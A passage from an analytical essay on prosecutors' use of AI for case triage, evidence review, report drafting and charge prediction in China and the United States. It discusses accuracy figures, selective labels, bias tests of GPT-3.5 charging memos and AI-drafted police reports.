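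Ranking by strength of evidence would suit an office that wants convictions, and INSLAW's study suggests that Washington's prosecutors were already ranking cases this way without software. But it also puts cases low on the list when they are weak only because nobody has worked on them yet. The storeroom case is seventh because the police have not spoken to the foreman, and one phone call could move it sharply up or down. A model trained on past convictions also lacks data on how the cases that prosecutors dropped would have ended, a problem known as selective labels.

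Ranking cases by seriousness is the easiest approach to defend in public, but a serious allegation can be false or impossible to prove, and an office that followed the ranking strictly might never reach minor cases such as shop theft. The design of the ranking matters too. PROMIS had a sensible measure of harm but ranked cases by arrest record instead.

It might be better to predict how much difference a prosecutor's attention would make now. Examining the phone promptly could help the rape case a lot, while the shop theft will probably end the same way if it waits until next month. This difference is much harder to predict, because case records show what happened and not what would have happened with more work. An office could get some of the benefit with simple rules, such as putting serious cases first and moving up any case whose evidence is about to be lost.

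### What American offices say they use

Heavy caseloads give American prosecutors good reason to want help with sorting. The Tennessee District Attorneys General Conference, which represents the state's elected prosecutors, puts the average caseload of an assistant prosecutor at 1,134. Its director told lawmakers in February 2026 that offices used AI for legal research, trial preparation and executive-assistant work. A spokesperson said that "AI does not handle any cases in any capacity", according to Hoodline's *Tennessee DAs Turn to AI to Tame Growing Caseloads* (2026).

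Other offices mostly describe tools for reviewing evidence. In KSL's *Salt Lake County prosecutors using AI to review evidence*, the county's district attorney says that the office uses AI to review evidence and that humans remain in control. Fleming (2026) reports in *DA’s office to use Memphis-made AI for case management* that prosecutors in Shelby County, Tennessee, have adopted a local start-up's evidence-management tool.

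In Clackamas County, Oregon, commissioners were due to vote in April 2026 on a ten-year, $2 million contract with Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras. *Clackamas County District Attorney’s office looks to spend on new AI tools* (Bartholomew, 2026) quotes county papers that mention evidence analysis, disclosure to the defence, trial preparation and exhibits, but not sorting cases. A senior prosecutor in King County, Washington, which was considering the same package, told Bartholomew that he worried less about using software to search footage for a red jacket than about using it to suggest whom to charge.

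MEO Advisors, a consultancy, proposes a model for the San Francisco district attorney's office that would score incoming arrests by complexity, public safety risk and likelihood of conviction, and help route low-level cases to diversion. The model is only a proposal. Its three criteria could rank the same cases very differently, so someone would have to decide how much each one counts.

None of these offices describes software that ranks incoming cases. Some may use it without saying so, since ordinary case-management software can sort files by offence or date, and few people would call that AI. Poor data may also make ranking difficult. At a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Examining Prosecution* (2025), the criminologist Don Stemen called the compatibility of prosecution data "incredibly problematic", because many agencies collect it in different systems. PROMIS, now half a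 century old, is better documented as a triage tool than any software these offices describe.

### When waiting becomes declining

One view is that a low rank is only a place in a queue. The case is still open and could move up next week, and nobody has judged it unworthy of prosecution. Every office with too few lawyers leaves some cases untouched, whether or not it uses software.

But the queue grows by 870 cases a month, so prosecutors will never reach some of the cases. In Zacatecas, the model also identifies the 1,000 cases least likely to finish, and Sobrino and colleagues estimated how many of these had probably passed the limitation period. The database does not record the exact form of each offence or the events that interrupt the period, so they made three estimates: 319 cases using the average period for each type of crime, 110 using the longest and 652 using the shortest. The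 cases were already old when the model first ranked them, so the software did not cause those delays. But if prosecutors use the ranking every week, similar cases will keep ending up at the bottom.

Dunlea (2026), in *Colorado criminal cases dismissed at higher rate when prosecutors face heavier workloads*, reports that charged cases are more likely to be dismissed and less likely to end in plea deals when prosecutors have more active cases. Nearly one in five felony cases filed in Denver and resolved in 2025 ended in outright dismissal.

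Openly declining a case has advantages over silently letting it lapse. The Safety and Justice Challenge (2022), which studied 15 American offices, points out that dropping a doomed case early can spare the defendant unnecessary detention and disruption to work and family, and spare the victim false hopes. A case that lapses unread has neither benefit, and it leaves the victim with no decision to challenge.

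A low rank therefore amounts to a declination when the office could have foreseen that the delay would make prosecution impossible. For the 300 cases at the top, the list is a suggestion that staff can ignore, but the cases at the bottom will lapse by default unless someone steps in. An office that describes its tool as decision support is probably thinking only of the cases at the top.

The Zacatecas team plans for staff to review the bottom of the list, which is more than most offices do. But the system flags a case only after the estimated limitation period has passed, when it may be too late to do anything except close it. The same calculation could flag cases six months before the deadline. A prosecutor would then have to read each file and either work on it or record a reason for dropping it. The office could also publish how many cases lapsed without anyone reading them.

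## Checking the evidence and writing the case report

Someone still has to review the evidence in a case that reaches the top of the list. In China, the file on a case with several suspects can fill more than a hundred volumes. In the United States, analysts can spend hundreds of hours reviewing the digital evidence in one case. Software now does part of this review in both countries, and in China it also drafts the report that supports the prosecutor's decision.

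### From scanned file to proposed opinion

*检察法律监督通用认知基础语言模型子系统（2026年升级改造）建设项目采购需求* (Shanghai People's Procuratorate, 2026) describes in unusual detail the software the procuratorate wanted to buy. The supplier has until 31 July 2027 to finish the work, so the document contains specifications and targets, not results.

The software must handle twelve common types of offence: dangerous driving, intentional injury, theft, fraud, drug offences, intentional damage to property, causing a serious traffic accident, illegal business operations, arranging prostitution, helping others commit crimes online, hiding the proceeds of crime, and "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", a broad public-order offence. An earlier version covered only dangerous driving, injury and theft.

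If the storeroom theft had happened in Shanghai, the file would go through five steps:

1. **Scan and classify.** The software turns the police file into searchable text, checks for blurred or crooked pages, and sorts the documents into at least 200 types. The procuratorate's existing language model cannot recognise official seals or handwritten signatures, so the supplier must add one that processes images.
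2. **Extract facts.** It picks out the people, times, places, actions and kinds of evidence, and links each alleged act to the documents that support it.
3. **Check legal requirements.** It marks whether each item meets the rules, has a defect or breaks the law. Another 22 checks cover police conduct, such as whether officers took a detained suspect to a detention centre within 24 hours. One looks for interview records so alike that an officer probably copied and pasted them.
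4. **Flag contradictions.** It compares times, property and statements. If the firm listed six missing tools and the footage showed the suspect carrying two, the software should point this out.
5. **Write the review report.** This internal document has five parts: the basic details of the case, the police's opinion, a review of the evidence, findings, and a proposed opinion.

The first four steps give the prosecutor information, and the fifth recommends an outcome. (Pudong, a district of Shanghai, has a separate tool for the charge itself.) The prosecutor can edit the text, add or remove evidence, and ask the software their own questions about a particular document. The software locks each passage once the prosecutor confirms it, but the prosecutor can unlock it.

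Each machine-written summary links to the exact words in the file that support it, so a prosecutor can check it quickly. But if the prosecutor edits the summary, the link stops working until the software analyses the evidence again. It would be better to keep the link and store both the original and edited summaries, which would also show supervisors what the prosecutor changed.

The software must also alert prosecutors to documents they have not opened. The specification does not require them to open these documents before confirming the text, but an office worried about prosecutors signing off in twenty seconds could add that requirement.

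The document sets these minimum targets, among others:

| Measure | Target |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of answers | 90% |
| Success rate on tasks with a set procedure | 95% |
| Cases supported | 500 a month |
| Documents generated | 1,000 a month |
| Procuratorates served | 20 |

It does not define an accurate answer or set a target for how many contradictions the software may miss. Parts of it also need proofreading. In the section on drug cases, the entry for showing promotional videos describes a check on copies of physical evidence, which was apparently pasted from the list of checks on the police. Suppliers and the procuratorate will have to fix such entries before anyone can test the software against them.

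### From required evidence to written reports

Shanghai had already tried to standardise evidence with software. Its High People's Court and the technology company iFlyTek built System 206, an assistant for criminal cases that is now in its fourth version. According to the Blavatnik School of Government, more than 400 officials from the courts, procuratorate and police advised about 300 iFlyTek staff on the legal standards to put into the code.

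The project began with standardisation, including automatic checks that the file contained every required piece of evidence. Official media presented the project as a remedy for three causes of wrongful decisions: weak or illegal evidence, poor examination of evidence, and differences between the officials handling cases. In 2019, a Shanghai police officer said that the software made it impossible for police to fabricate or omit evidence. This was surely an exaggeration, because a checklist can reveal a missing statement or signature but would not detect an invented statement with all the right signatures.

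Software also drafted prosecutors' documents before the current language models existed. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in China's Criminal Justice System* (Guo and Yang, 2025) describes a system in Jiangsu province that generates review reports, indictments and lists of further enquiries for the police, and another in Guizhou province that uses a model of each crime to help prosecutors construct the facts. Guo and Yang see the Jiangsu system as an assistant that takes over repetitive work, but think the Guizhou system could influence how prosecutors judge the facts. The software in Shanghai's specification would combine the two systems' functions by organising the evidence and then writing findings from it.

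The Jiangsu system also tracks the number and quality of each prosecutor's cases, and the results can affect promotion. This might make a prosecutor hesitate to depart from a draft, though Guo and Yang give no evidence that correcting one counts against anyone.

In 2025, the Supreme People's Procuratorate issued a national pilot plan for software of this kind. Under its "1+N" model, the national body and selected provinces pool equipment, staff and technical skills. Anhui province's system, launched in April 2025, has ten functions, including reviewing files, drafting documents, detecting inconsistencies and recommending statutes. Official reports describe thousands of cases and much shorter review times, according to the Blavatnik School of Government.

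Shandong, one of the first pilot provinces, has published more figures. *人智协同，赋能高质效办案* (Wang and Li, 2026), an article in the procuratorate's own newspaper, reports that developers began work on the province's system in June 2024, using Alibaba's Qwen and other language models. Procuratorates at all three levels in the province began using it in early 2025. By April 2026, it covered seven common offences and had assisted in more than 27,000 cases, and its functions had been used over a million times. That is about 37 uses per case, so prosecutors appear to use it regularly, but these figures do not measure how often it was right.

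A prosecutor in the city of Jinan told Wang and Li that reading the file in a large case used to take weeks. Now the software quickly produces reading notes, including an analysis of contradictions, and the prosecutor decides the facts after careful thought and a personal review. Some of the time saved must come from not typing notes. But if prosecutors save weeks, they are probably also reading less of the file, and an office should find out how much less.

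### What 90% accuracy would mean

Suppose a case needs ten checks and the software gets each one right 90% of the time. Suppose also that the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one check makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all ten are right is then:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

All ten checks would be right in only about 35% of cases. At 500 cases a month, about 326 would contain at least one error. To raise the 35% to 90%, each check would have to be right about 99% of the time.

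In practice, the errors would not be fully independent. A blurred scan of the storeroom suspect's interview could spoil the extraction of his account, the check for his signature and the comparison with other statements. In the extreme case, where errors always occurred together, all ten checks would be right in 90% of cases and wrong in the other 10%. The software would still make 500 errors a month, but they would all fall in 50 cases. A supervisor who found one error would then know to reread the whole file, which she could not infer from one error if they were scattered across cases.

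Accuracy will also vary by offence. A drink-driving case often depends on one laboratory result, while "picking quarrels" requires a judgment about how serious the behaviour was. An average accuracy of 90% could include very poor results on the vaguer offences, so a buyer should ask for separate figures for each offence.

Accuracy is the wrong measure for rare defects. If one interview record in twenty has a serious defect, software that never flagged anything would be 95% accurate and beat Shanghai's target. An office needs to know what share of the real defects the software finds, and what share of its warnings are correct. It could test this by taking closed files, removing a statement or changing a date in some, and counting how many alterations the software catches.

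A prosecutor's review may not be independent of the software. Suppose the software misses 10% of contradictions, and a prosecutor reading the whole file misses 20%. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 2% get past both. But if the prosecutor reads only the software's summary, they will have little chance of noticing what it left out, and close to 10% will get past both.

### How a summary shapes the charge

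One summary of the storeroom file might state that the suspect entered at night with a key he had never returned, took tools worth £900, and denied theft in his interview. Another might add that he said the foreman had lent him the tools, and that nobody has asked the foreman.

Both summaries are accurate, and neither proposes a charge. But a prosecutor who reads the shorter one will probably start choosing between theft and burglary, while a prosecutor who reads the longer one will ask the police to speak to the foreman. If the foreman confirms the loan, the case ends. Marking each sentence as true or false would not reveal this difference between the summaries.

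The other checks might not catch the omission. A check for contradictions would find none between the suspect and the foreman, because the file contains no statement from the foreman. A standard checklist for theft might require a statement from the owner, a valuation and any footage, but would probably not mention a foreman. A language model could find the gap if a prosecutor asked it to list all the suspect's unchecked claims. Shanghai's specification allows such questions, but a prosecutor who has seen only the shorter summary has no particular reason to ask one.

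Reasons not to prosecute are especially easy to miss. Software that organises a file around the legal elements of an offence will look for the taking, the value and the intent. The suspect's motive or an offer to pay for the tools may prove none of these, but could persuade a prosecutor to drop the case or divert the suspect. Shanghai's specification lists identity, occupation, previous offences, detention and defence lawyer among the details to collect about a suspect, but not compensation or the victim's wishes. An office that wants its prosecutors to keep using their discretion should require the supplier to add them.

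The police's account can also carry over into the prosecutor's report. The Shanghai software must take the facts and the suggested offence from the police's written opinion and replace phrases such as "our bureau" with wording suited to a prosecutor. This is reasonable in a section that records the police's view, but it becomes a problem if the same account reappears under the findings and the prosecutor mistakes it for an independent assessment.

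Fei and Wu (2025), in *深入推进人工智能在检察领域探索应用*, argue that an AI conclusion should have legal effect only after a prosecutor has reviewed it independently and in substance. They also want prosecutors to tell people when an algorithm could materially affect their rights, and to let them object. The right to object to a summary would be of little use unless the defence could compare the summary with the file, because the suspect would otherwise have no way of knowing that it left out the foreman.

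### Footage and police reports in American offices

American prosecutors mostly describe using AI to review digital evidence, not to write a formal report with a proposed opinion. In Route Fifty's *Prosecutors turn to AI for evidence management and analysis* (2025), the chief investigator for the district attorney in Monterey County, California, says digital evidence is now a key part of almost every case. It comes from body cameras, in-car cameras, phones and home surveillance systems.

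Salt Lake County's prosecutors also use AI to review evidence, with humans in control, according to the district attorney quoted by KSL. But even a tool at the *inform* level influences what the prosecutor sees. For example, if software transcribes body-camera footage and marks the key moments, the transcript may omit a gesture or a silence, and the prosecutor may never watch the unmarked footage.

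Pacific Coast Business Times' *AI used cautiously by VC prosecutors, public defenders* (2026) reports that the district attorney's and public defender's offices in Ventura County, California, both use AI and see advantages and drawbacks in it. A defence lawyer with software similar to the prosecutor's has a better chance of finding what the prosecutor's search missed, but in most cases this happens only after the charge.

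Prosecutors have been warier of AI that police use to write their reports. Axon's Draft One, for example, turns the audio from an officer's body camera into a draft report for the officer to edit. Techdirt's *body cameras* reports that Axon's chief executive thinks it could free up a quarter of an officer's time. It also mentions a report-writing AI in Utah that wrote that an officer had turned into a frog. Any prosecutor would notice that error, but an ordinary sentence that the officer never said, and only half remembers, is much harder to spot.

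Jones (2026) reports in *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* that a small but growing number of police departments in the state use AI to draft reports, and that the prosecutor in Wayne County, which includes Detroit, has urged caution. Prosecutors usually rely on the police report to decide what to charge, and the officer may later have to defend the report in court. If the prosecutor's office also uses AI to summarise the report, the prosecutor could be reading an AI summary of a report that another AI tool drafted.

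This problem has already affected cases in Arizona. A state trooper's report on a drink-driving arrest in October 2026 ended with a note that the trooper had written it with help from an AI tool called Truleo. The trooper had reported a smell of alcohol, open containers and all six signs of intoxication in a roadside test. Daniel Fenzel, a court commissioner in Maricopa County, nevertheless released the driver. He could not find probable cause because he could not tell whether AI had written the factual allegations, according to ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026). The case could still go ahead.

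Henderson (2026) reports in *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* that, according to the trooper's note, all the facts came from the officer's own account. Police policy also required the trooper to check the draft against the footage and a supervisor to review it. Fenzel could not tell from the note or the policy which words the software had written or what the trooper had changed.

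In a second case, police in the town of Gilbert used Draft One for a report on a domestic disturbance. Fenzel rejected the most serious charge, aggravated assault, because of an ordinary gap in the evidence. The report contained too little to show that the alleged victim reasonably feared immediate injury. Fenzel let the lesser charges stand but gave the evidence limited weight because the report did not explain how much the software had contributed.

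The county's prosecutors responded by emailing suggested wording to police agencies. *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, 2026) reports on the email, and *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (Focal News, 2026) describes its text. An officer would state that AI served "solely as an administrative writing aid" for grammar, organisation, formatting and clarity, and did not establish any facts. The prosecutors admitted in the email that they did not yet know what judges expected.

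That statement may suit a tool that tidies an officer's own draft, but it fits Draft One less well because Draft One writes the first version itself. A better record would include both the machine's draft and the officer's final report, so that a prosecutor could compare them before charging anyone.

Prosecutors in Nevada County, California, repeatedly used generative AI that added mistakes to criminal court filings in late 2025. A state appeals court has appointed a judge to consider whether to sanction the district attorney, according to CalMatters' *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases* (2026). Judges and defence lawyers read court filings, but a mistake in an internal review report like the ones in Shanghai could determine the charge without anyone outside the prosecutors' office seeing it.

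### What a second reader could find

The best argument for these tools is that prosecutors have never read everything themselves. In Multnomah County, Oregon, staff in a unit of the district attorney's office review digital evidence, summarise footage for prosecutors, and flag possible constitutional problems with searches, statements and officers' conduct. Their summaries can leave things out too. To judge the software fairly, we should therefore compare it with a busy analyst or, in a small office, with having no one to review the evidence.

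Software can also make comparisons that people would rarely attempt. A file with 40 interview records contains 780 possible pairs, and few prosecutors would check them all for copied passages. Fei and Wu describe AI as a "second pair of eyes" that can cross-check chat logs and bank transactions and point out contradictions or blind spots. In 2009, prosecutors in Gansu refused an arrest because of contradictions in Zhao's confession, the kind of problem AI should look for. A person found those contradictions, but a prosecutor who is more tired or has less time might miss similar ones.

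The missed material may well help the suspect. JusticeText, which sells evidence-review software to public defenders, quotes a leader of the Santa Cruz County public defender's office in California as saying that body-camera footage may show details that a police report leaves out. The claim helps the company sell its software, but it is sound. If the foreman told an officer that he sometimes lent out tools, the only record might be in the fourth hour of footage from a second officer's camera. A search for "lent" or "borrowed" could find it in seconds.

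Such a search also helps American prosecutors meet their legal duty to disclose important evidence that favours the defence, including evidence they overlooked themselves. The district attorney's office in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is spending a grant of over $350,000 on an AI tool that will help it blur faces, catalogue footage and send it to the defence more quickly. A senior prosecutor there told WPXI that defence lawyers would have more time to go through the evidence with their clients.

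One of the better Chinese examples is a tool that helps prosecutors end duplicate cases. Prosecutors in the Shandong city of Linyi noticed that police in two places had each opened a case against the same man over a single sale of a bank card. They built a program that finds such duplicates by comparing court judgments, administrative penalties and closed investigations. Prosecutors can then press the police to withdraw them. The duplicates would be hard to find by hand because the records are kept in different places. Wang and Li report that more than 330 local procuratorates have used the program.

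The benefit depends on what an office asks the software to find. A search for evidence of theft will return the key, the footage and the missing tools. A separate search for anything that supports the suspect's account might return material about the foreman. An office could run both searches on every file and require the prosecutor to open the second set of results before confirming the report.

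## Choosing the charge

After confirming the facts, a prosecutor has to decide which offence to charge. In December 2021, newspapers reported that an "AI prosecutor" in Shanghai could do this with 97% accuracy. Language models can now write the memo arguing for the charge. The published evidence on both kinds of tool is weakest on whether they can recognise a case that should not be charged.

### The "AI prosecutor" in Pudong

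The reports trace to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese scientists develop AI 'prosecutor' that can press its own charges* (2021), which described a paper in the Chinese journal *Management Review*. The lead scientist was Shi Yong, who directed a big-data laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The procuratorate in Pudong, a district of Shanghai, built and tested the program.

The team trained the program on more than 17,000 cases from 2015 to 2020. It reduced a written description of each case to 1,000 features, most of them too small or abstract to mean anything to a person. It then named one of eight offences: theft, fraud, credit card fraud, intentional injury, dangerous driving, obstructing officials at work, running a gambling business, or "picking quarrels and provoking trouble". The researchers reported that it was right more than 97% of the time. It could run on a desktop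 computer, which mattered because prosecutors lacked the large machines that commercial language software often needed.

People wrote the case descriptions, but the South China Morning Post does not say whether they were police officers or prosecutors, or whether they wrote before or after someone chose the charge. The program did not weigh the evidence. System 206, the older Shanghai assistant, would do that after the program named the offence. An English prosecutor, by contrast, has to check the evidence before charging.

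Every output the newspaper describes is an offence. It does not mention "no charge" as a possible output or report that prosecutors used the program on live cases. Shi and colleagues wrote that the program could replace prosecutors in decision-making "to a certain extent", but they were describing what it could do in tests. They expected upgrades to let it recognise rarer crimes and bring several charges against one suspect.

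Other outlets made the program sound more powerful. The Washington Examiner's *Chinese researchers develop AI 'prosecutor' that can press charges for dissent* described one vague public-order offence as a charge of dissent. Science and Technology Daily's *AI Prosecutor Gets Better at Handling Crime* (2022) said that the program could judge whether a person was guilty, and that the team had tested it on the 17,000 cases, which the original story describes as training data. It also quoted Shi as saying that AI cannot replace human decision-making. The original story attributes that remark to an anonymous prosecutor in Guangzhou who was criticising the idea. The same person asked whether a prosecutor, the machine or the algorithm's designer would take responsibility for a mistake.

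### How a program picks an offence

The newspaper gives little detail about the Pudong program's design, but researchers have published many similar ones. Luo, Feng and colleagues, in *Learning to Predict Charges for Criminal Cases with Legal Basis*, define the task as finding the appropriate charges from a description of the facts. Suppose the storeroom theft had happened in Shanghai and an office used a recent program of this kind. It would work roughly as follows:

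1. An assistant writes that the suspect entered his former employer's storeroom at night with a key he had kept, took power tools, and says the foreman lent them to him.
2. The program turns the words into numbers. Qiu and Yu (2025), in *基于BERT并融合法律事件信息的罪名预测方法*, use BERT, a language model that represents each word in the context of the words around it.
3. A second model picks out the types of legal event in the description, such as an entry and a taking, and puts them in a sequence. The program combines this sequence with the numbers from BERT.
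4. The program gives every offence a score and names the one with the highest.

Luo and colleagues had the program pick out the relevant articles of the criminal code as well as predict the charge. This gave the user a legal basis to check and made the predicted charges more accurate.

The scoring step explains why many such programs cannot decline a case. Suppose theft scores 4, fraud 1.5, picking quarrels 0.5, and the other five offences 0. A common formula turns these scores into shares of 100% by raising the number *e*, about 2.718, to the power of each score and dividing by the total. For theft:

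e⁴ ÷ (e⁴ + e¹·⁵ + e⁰·⁵ + 5) ≈ 54.6 ÷ 65.7 ≈ 0.83

The program would report 83% for theft. That percentage depends only on the differences between the eight scores, so it would be the same if the description fitted every offence badly and all the scores were 3 points lower. A program of this type can decline a case only if its designers add "no charge" as a ninth answer and train it on cases that prosecutors dropped.

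A fixed list of offences causes a similar problem. If the suspect had still worked for the firm and been in charge of the storeroom, a Chinese prosecutor might have considered embezzlement by an employee. That offence is not among the eight on Pudong's list, so the program would have had to pick another, probably theft with high confidence.

Wei, Qi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Through the MUD* that most charge-prediction datasets contain cases with a single defendant, while real cases often have several. If three men stole tools and a fourth only bought them afterwards, a charge-prediction program would have to work out who did what before it could predict a charge for any of them.

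### What 97% measures

Researchers test a program like this by comparing its answers with the charges in past cases, so the 97% is best read as how often it agrees with earlier prosecutors. When the program and a prosecutor disagree, either may be wrong. Chinese courts acquit fewer than one defendant in a thousand, so doubtful charges in the records were rarely corrected by an acquittal.

The figure also applies only to cases that ended in a charge, because a case that prosecutors dropped has no offence to compare with the program's answer. (This is an example of the selective labels problem.) In 2025, Chinese prosecutors charged about 80% of the suspects whose cases they decided. Suppose an office gave the program every case that reached it, and that its cases followed the national pattern. The program would name an offence for everyone, including the 20% whom prosecutors would not have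 charged. Its agreement with the prosecutors' full decisions would then be:

0.80 × 0.97 ≈ 0.78

A program with 97% accuracy at naming offences would match only about 78% of charging decisions. The additional disagreements would all involve people whom prosecutors would not have charged.

For scale, 3% of the 1,404,000 people prosecuted in China in 2025 is about 42,000. The Pudong program covers only eight offences and the data are older, so this is not an estimate of how many people it would charge wrongly.

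The wording of a case description could make it easier for a program to predict the charge. Chien, Chang and Sun (2023), in *Legal knowledge management for prosecutors based on judgment prediction and error analysis*, note that existing datasets mainly use court verdicts. A judge who has convicted someone of theft will naturally describe the facts in a way that supports theft. The phrase "he secretly took the tools" gives a program most of the answer, while a police file might mention only an empty shelf and an argument about whether the tools were lent. An office should therefore test a program on descriptions written before anyone chose the charge.

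The 97% is an average, like Shanghai's 90% target for its case-report software. If 50 of 1,000 test cases are for picking quarrels, a program can get 30 of them wrong and still score 97% by getting the other 950 right. Real data can be much more imbalanced. In one Chinese dataset, the ten most common charges account for about 78% of cases and the fifty rarest for less than 0.5%.

Researchers often report macro-F1, a measure that counts every offence equally. For each offence, they combine the share of the program's answers that were right with the share of real cases the program found, and then average the results across offences. By adding the sequence of events, Qiu and Yu improved macro-F1 by an average of 3.12 percentage points over earlier models.

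Chien and colleagues propose a more cautious use of charge prediction. They train a program on indictments, the documents in which prosecutors set out charges, and look for cases where its prediction differs from the prosecutor's decision. A prosecutor who has already chosen burglary could learn that similar descriptions usually led to theft charges, and then reread the file. This keeps the software at the *inform* level. It would still miss a case in which the program predicted theft and the prosecutor chose theft, but the foreman really had lent the tools.

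### An offence whose past charges are disputed

Agreement with past prosecutors is a reasonable first test of charging software for dangerous driving, where most people would accept most past charges. It is a poor test for "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", which the South China Morning Post describes as a catch-all charge that authorities often use to stifle dissent. The offence includes harassing people, damaging property and causing disorder in a public place, if the behaviour is serious enough.

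Suppose a retired teacher stands outside a government office with a sign about an unpaid pension, and a crowd gathers. Prosecutors might disagree about whether this is serious public disorder or a lawful complaint. If those in the training data usually charged people like the teacher, a program that did the same would score well, and one that distinguished protest from disorder better than they did would score worse.

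The program can choose from only eight offences, so it would also have to charge the teacher with one of them, and picking quarrels would probably be the closest match. The Washington Examiner's headline was exaggerated, because nobody designed the program to look for dissent, but the program could still reproduce a pattern of charging dissenters.

The Guangzhou prosecutor made the related criticism that a program could charge only based on past experience and could not foresee how the public would react to a case as society changed. Prosecutors can stop bringing a kind of case when they come to see it as unjust. A program trained on cases from 2015 to 2020 would keep recommending the old charge until someone retrained it. If prosecutors had followed its recommendations in the meantime, the new training data would contain the same pattern.

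### A chatbot's memo on a minor arrest

American companies sell prosecutors a different kind of tool, which writes the charge and the reasoning behind it. ProsecutionAI advertises a "first draft of potential charges" and promises to cut a day's work to an hour. Callidus, which also sells tools for prosecutors, calls its product "a Turbocharged ChatGPT for Criminal Law". Some prosecutors' offices say they already use AI to draft charging documents, according to *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo, 2026), a study in a Columbia law journal.

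Pulvino and colleagues tested whether a chatbot would treat Black and White suspects differently. They obtained police reports from Buffalo, Seattle and Oklahoma City, and randomly chose 20 that described arrests for shoplifting, petty theft, drug possession or possession with intent to sell. They made 30 versions of each report, half with names common among Black men and half with names common among White men, and also stated the suspect's race.

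They then altered each report to weaken the case. Eight reports got a minor flaw, such as a small inconsistency, and four got a moderate one that might make the evidence unreliable. The other eight got a severe flaw, such as an unconstitutional search or a suspect the police had misidentified.

The team gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo four prompts, a short one and a longer one for each of two roles. The user was either a prosecutor who wanted a memo recommending whether to charge or a defence lawyer who wanted to know what the prosecutor would do. In the longer prosecutor prompt, the user also asked the model to consider diversion, missing facts and the office's limited resources. The team ran each prompt 30 times on every version, which produced about 144,000 responses.

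Each response included a score for how strongly the memo favoured prosecution. On a 100-point scale, anything above 50 favoured filing charges. The study's regression results imply approximately these averages:

| Prompt | No added flaw | Moderate flaw | Severe flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor, short | 88 | 85 | 60 |
| Prosecutor, long | 80 | 74 | 49 |
| Defence, short | 85 | 83 | 70 |
| Defence, long | 74 | 68 | 39 |

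The average fell below 50 only when a severe flaw came with a long prompt. Moderate flaws, which could make evidence inadmissible, lowered the average by at most 6 points. The suspect's race made a difference of less than half a point, which could easily be chance.

Some individual results are hard to defend. A school pupil caught with a marijuana vape got an average score of 68.5, and a person accused of shoplifting $13 of goods got 70.9, although many American offices would divert or drop such cases. In another report, the police had stopped someone only for handing out flyers on a public pavement and then found one or two grams of crack cocaine. A memo recommended prosecution, citing the seriousness of the offence, but did not mention that a court would probably exclude the drugs.

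Even among memos that mentioned a legal problem, 36% recommended prosecution. This figure is rough because the team detected legal problems by searching for words such as "weak", "footage" and "accused", which can also appear in memos that describe no legal problem. But the flyer memo shows the same failure and doesn't depend on keywords. An unlawful search can end a drugs case, but the model often treated it as one factor to balance against public safety.

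Pulvino and colleagues suggest that the tilt comes from the text companies use to train these models. Prosecutors and police publish charges and press releases, while defence lawyers usually avoid publicity, and cases that prosecutors drop produce little text. This is plausible, though the experiment did not test it. The Pudong data had a similar gap, because the missing cases were the ones that ended without a charge.

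The results are better evidence that the model missed legal flaws than that it was too harsh in general. The team could check for missed flaws by comparing two versions of the same report, one with the flaw and one without. They had no decisions by human prosecutors on the unaltered reports to compare with the model's, and prosecutors might also have charged many of these suspects.

The defence prompts are even weaker evidence. A defence lawyer who asks what the prosecutor will do wants an accurate prediction, so a high score may not mean the model favoured prosecution. The short prosecutor's prompt was also ambiguous. It requested a number showing "the certainty of our recommendation" before specifying that a low number meant dismissal, so a model could have used a high number to recommend dismissal with certainty.

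The study also raises a democratic objection. American voters elect most local prosecutors, and some have promised not to charge minor shoplifting or drug possession. A model that recommends charging these cases could gradually undo that policy. An office could try to prevent this by putting its policy in the prompt, but the experiment's prompts contained no local policy, so it did not test how well that would work.

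### Newer models and a shooting in Albuquerque

OpenAI has released several generations of models since GPT-3.5-Turbo, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and the GPT-6 series, but nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Columbia experiment with them. The newer models reason much better about law and would probably catch many of the flaws that GPT-3.5-Turbo missed, so the scores above are not a reliable basis for predicting how a current product would perform.

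Models that reason better can still be biased by the order of evidence. In a test with simplified criminal cases, GPT-4o's judgments depended on whether it read the incriminating or the exonerating evidence first. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, but less strongly. This matters for charging because a police file usually presents the accusation before the suspect's explanation.

Pulvino and colleagues warn that newer models could also show racial bias that the older one did not, because they detect subtler signals, such as what a name suggests about race. Their experiment gives this idea limited support, since the reports stated each suspect's race and GPT-3.5-Turbo did not have to infer it. But the warning is a good reason to test every new version for both problems.

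Two current chatbots may also recommend different charges for the same case. The New Atlantis' *How to Keep AI From Destroying Prosecution*, an essay co-written by a former trial attorney, starts from a 2021 incident in Albuquerque, New Mexico. Someone in a car fired shots while a sheriff's deputy was nearby, and nobody was hurt. According to the essay, if you give Claude and ChatGPT the news report and ask for a charging memo, one may recommend attempted murder and the other aggravated assault. Both memos are also likely to contain invented facts, such as body camera footage when there was only a dashboard camera. The essay doesn't give the model versions or the number of attempts, so the example doesn't show how often chatbots recommend different charges.

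In a real New Mexico case, a prosecutor had to decide how to charge a suspect who had fired a gun. Attempted first-degree murder in the state requires proof that the suspect deliberately intended to kill, and courts do not presume this from the firing of a gun. The dashboard camera recorded the shots but not the suspect. The defence could argue that they were warning shots, or that someone who wanted to kill from close range would not have missed. The prosecutor chose aggravated assault on a peace officer, which carried a comparable sentence and did not require proof of an intent to kill. The suspect was convicted.

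According to the news report, bullets hit the deputy's car several times, but in fact none did. A chatbot working from that report would have a much stronger argument for attempted murder than the evidence justified, even if it applied the law correctly. The Pudong program also depended on how accurately someone had described the case.

The New Atlantis argues that greater accuracy would not solve the underlying problem, because a prosecutor must be able to explain and defend a decision, and a chatbot leaves no record of the reasoning that produced its answer. It proposes that software should always give the same result for the same facts and rules, and that an office should approve those rules before the software uses them.

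Consistency of this kind would make the software easier to check, but the charge could still be wrong. A program that recommended attempted murder after every shooting would be consistent even when the facts didn't support that charge. Human prosecutors also disagree with one another, and the reasons for the Albuquerque decision did not appear in the indictment. But a supervisor can ask prosecutors for their reasons and judge whether the answer makes sense.

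### Errors in Nevada County's briefs

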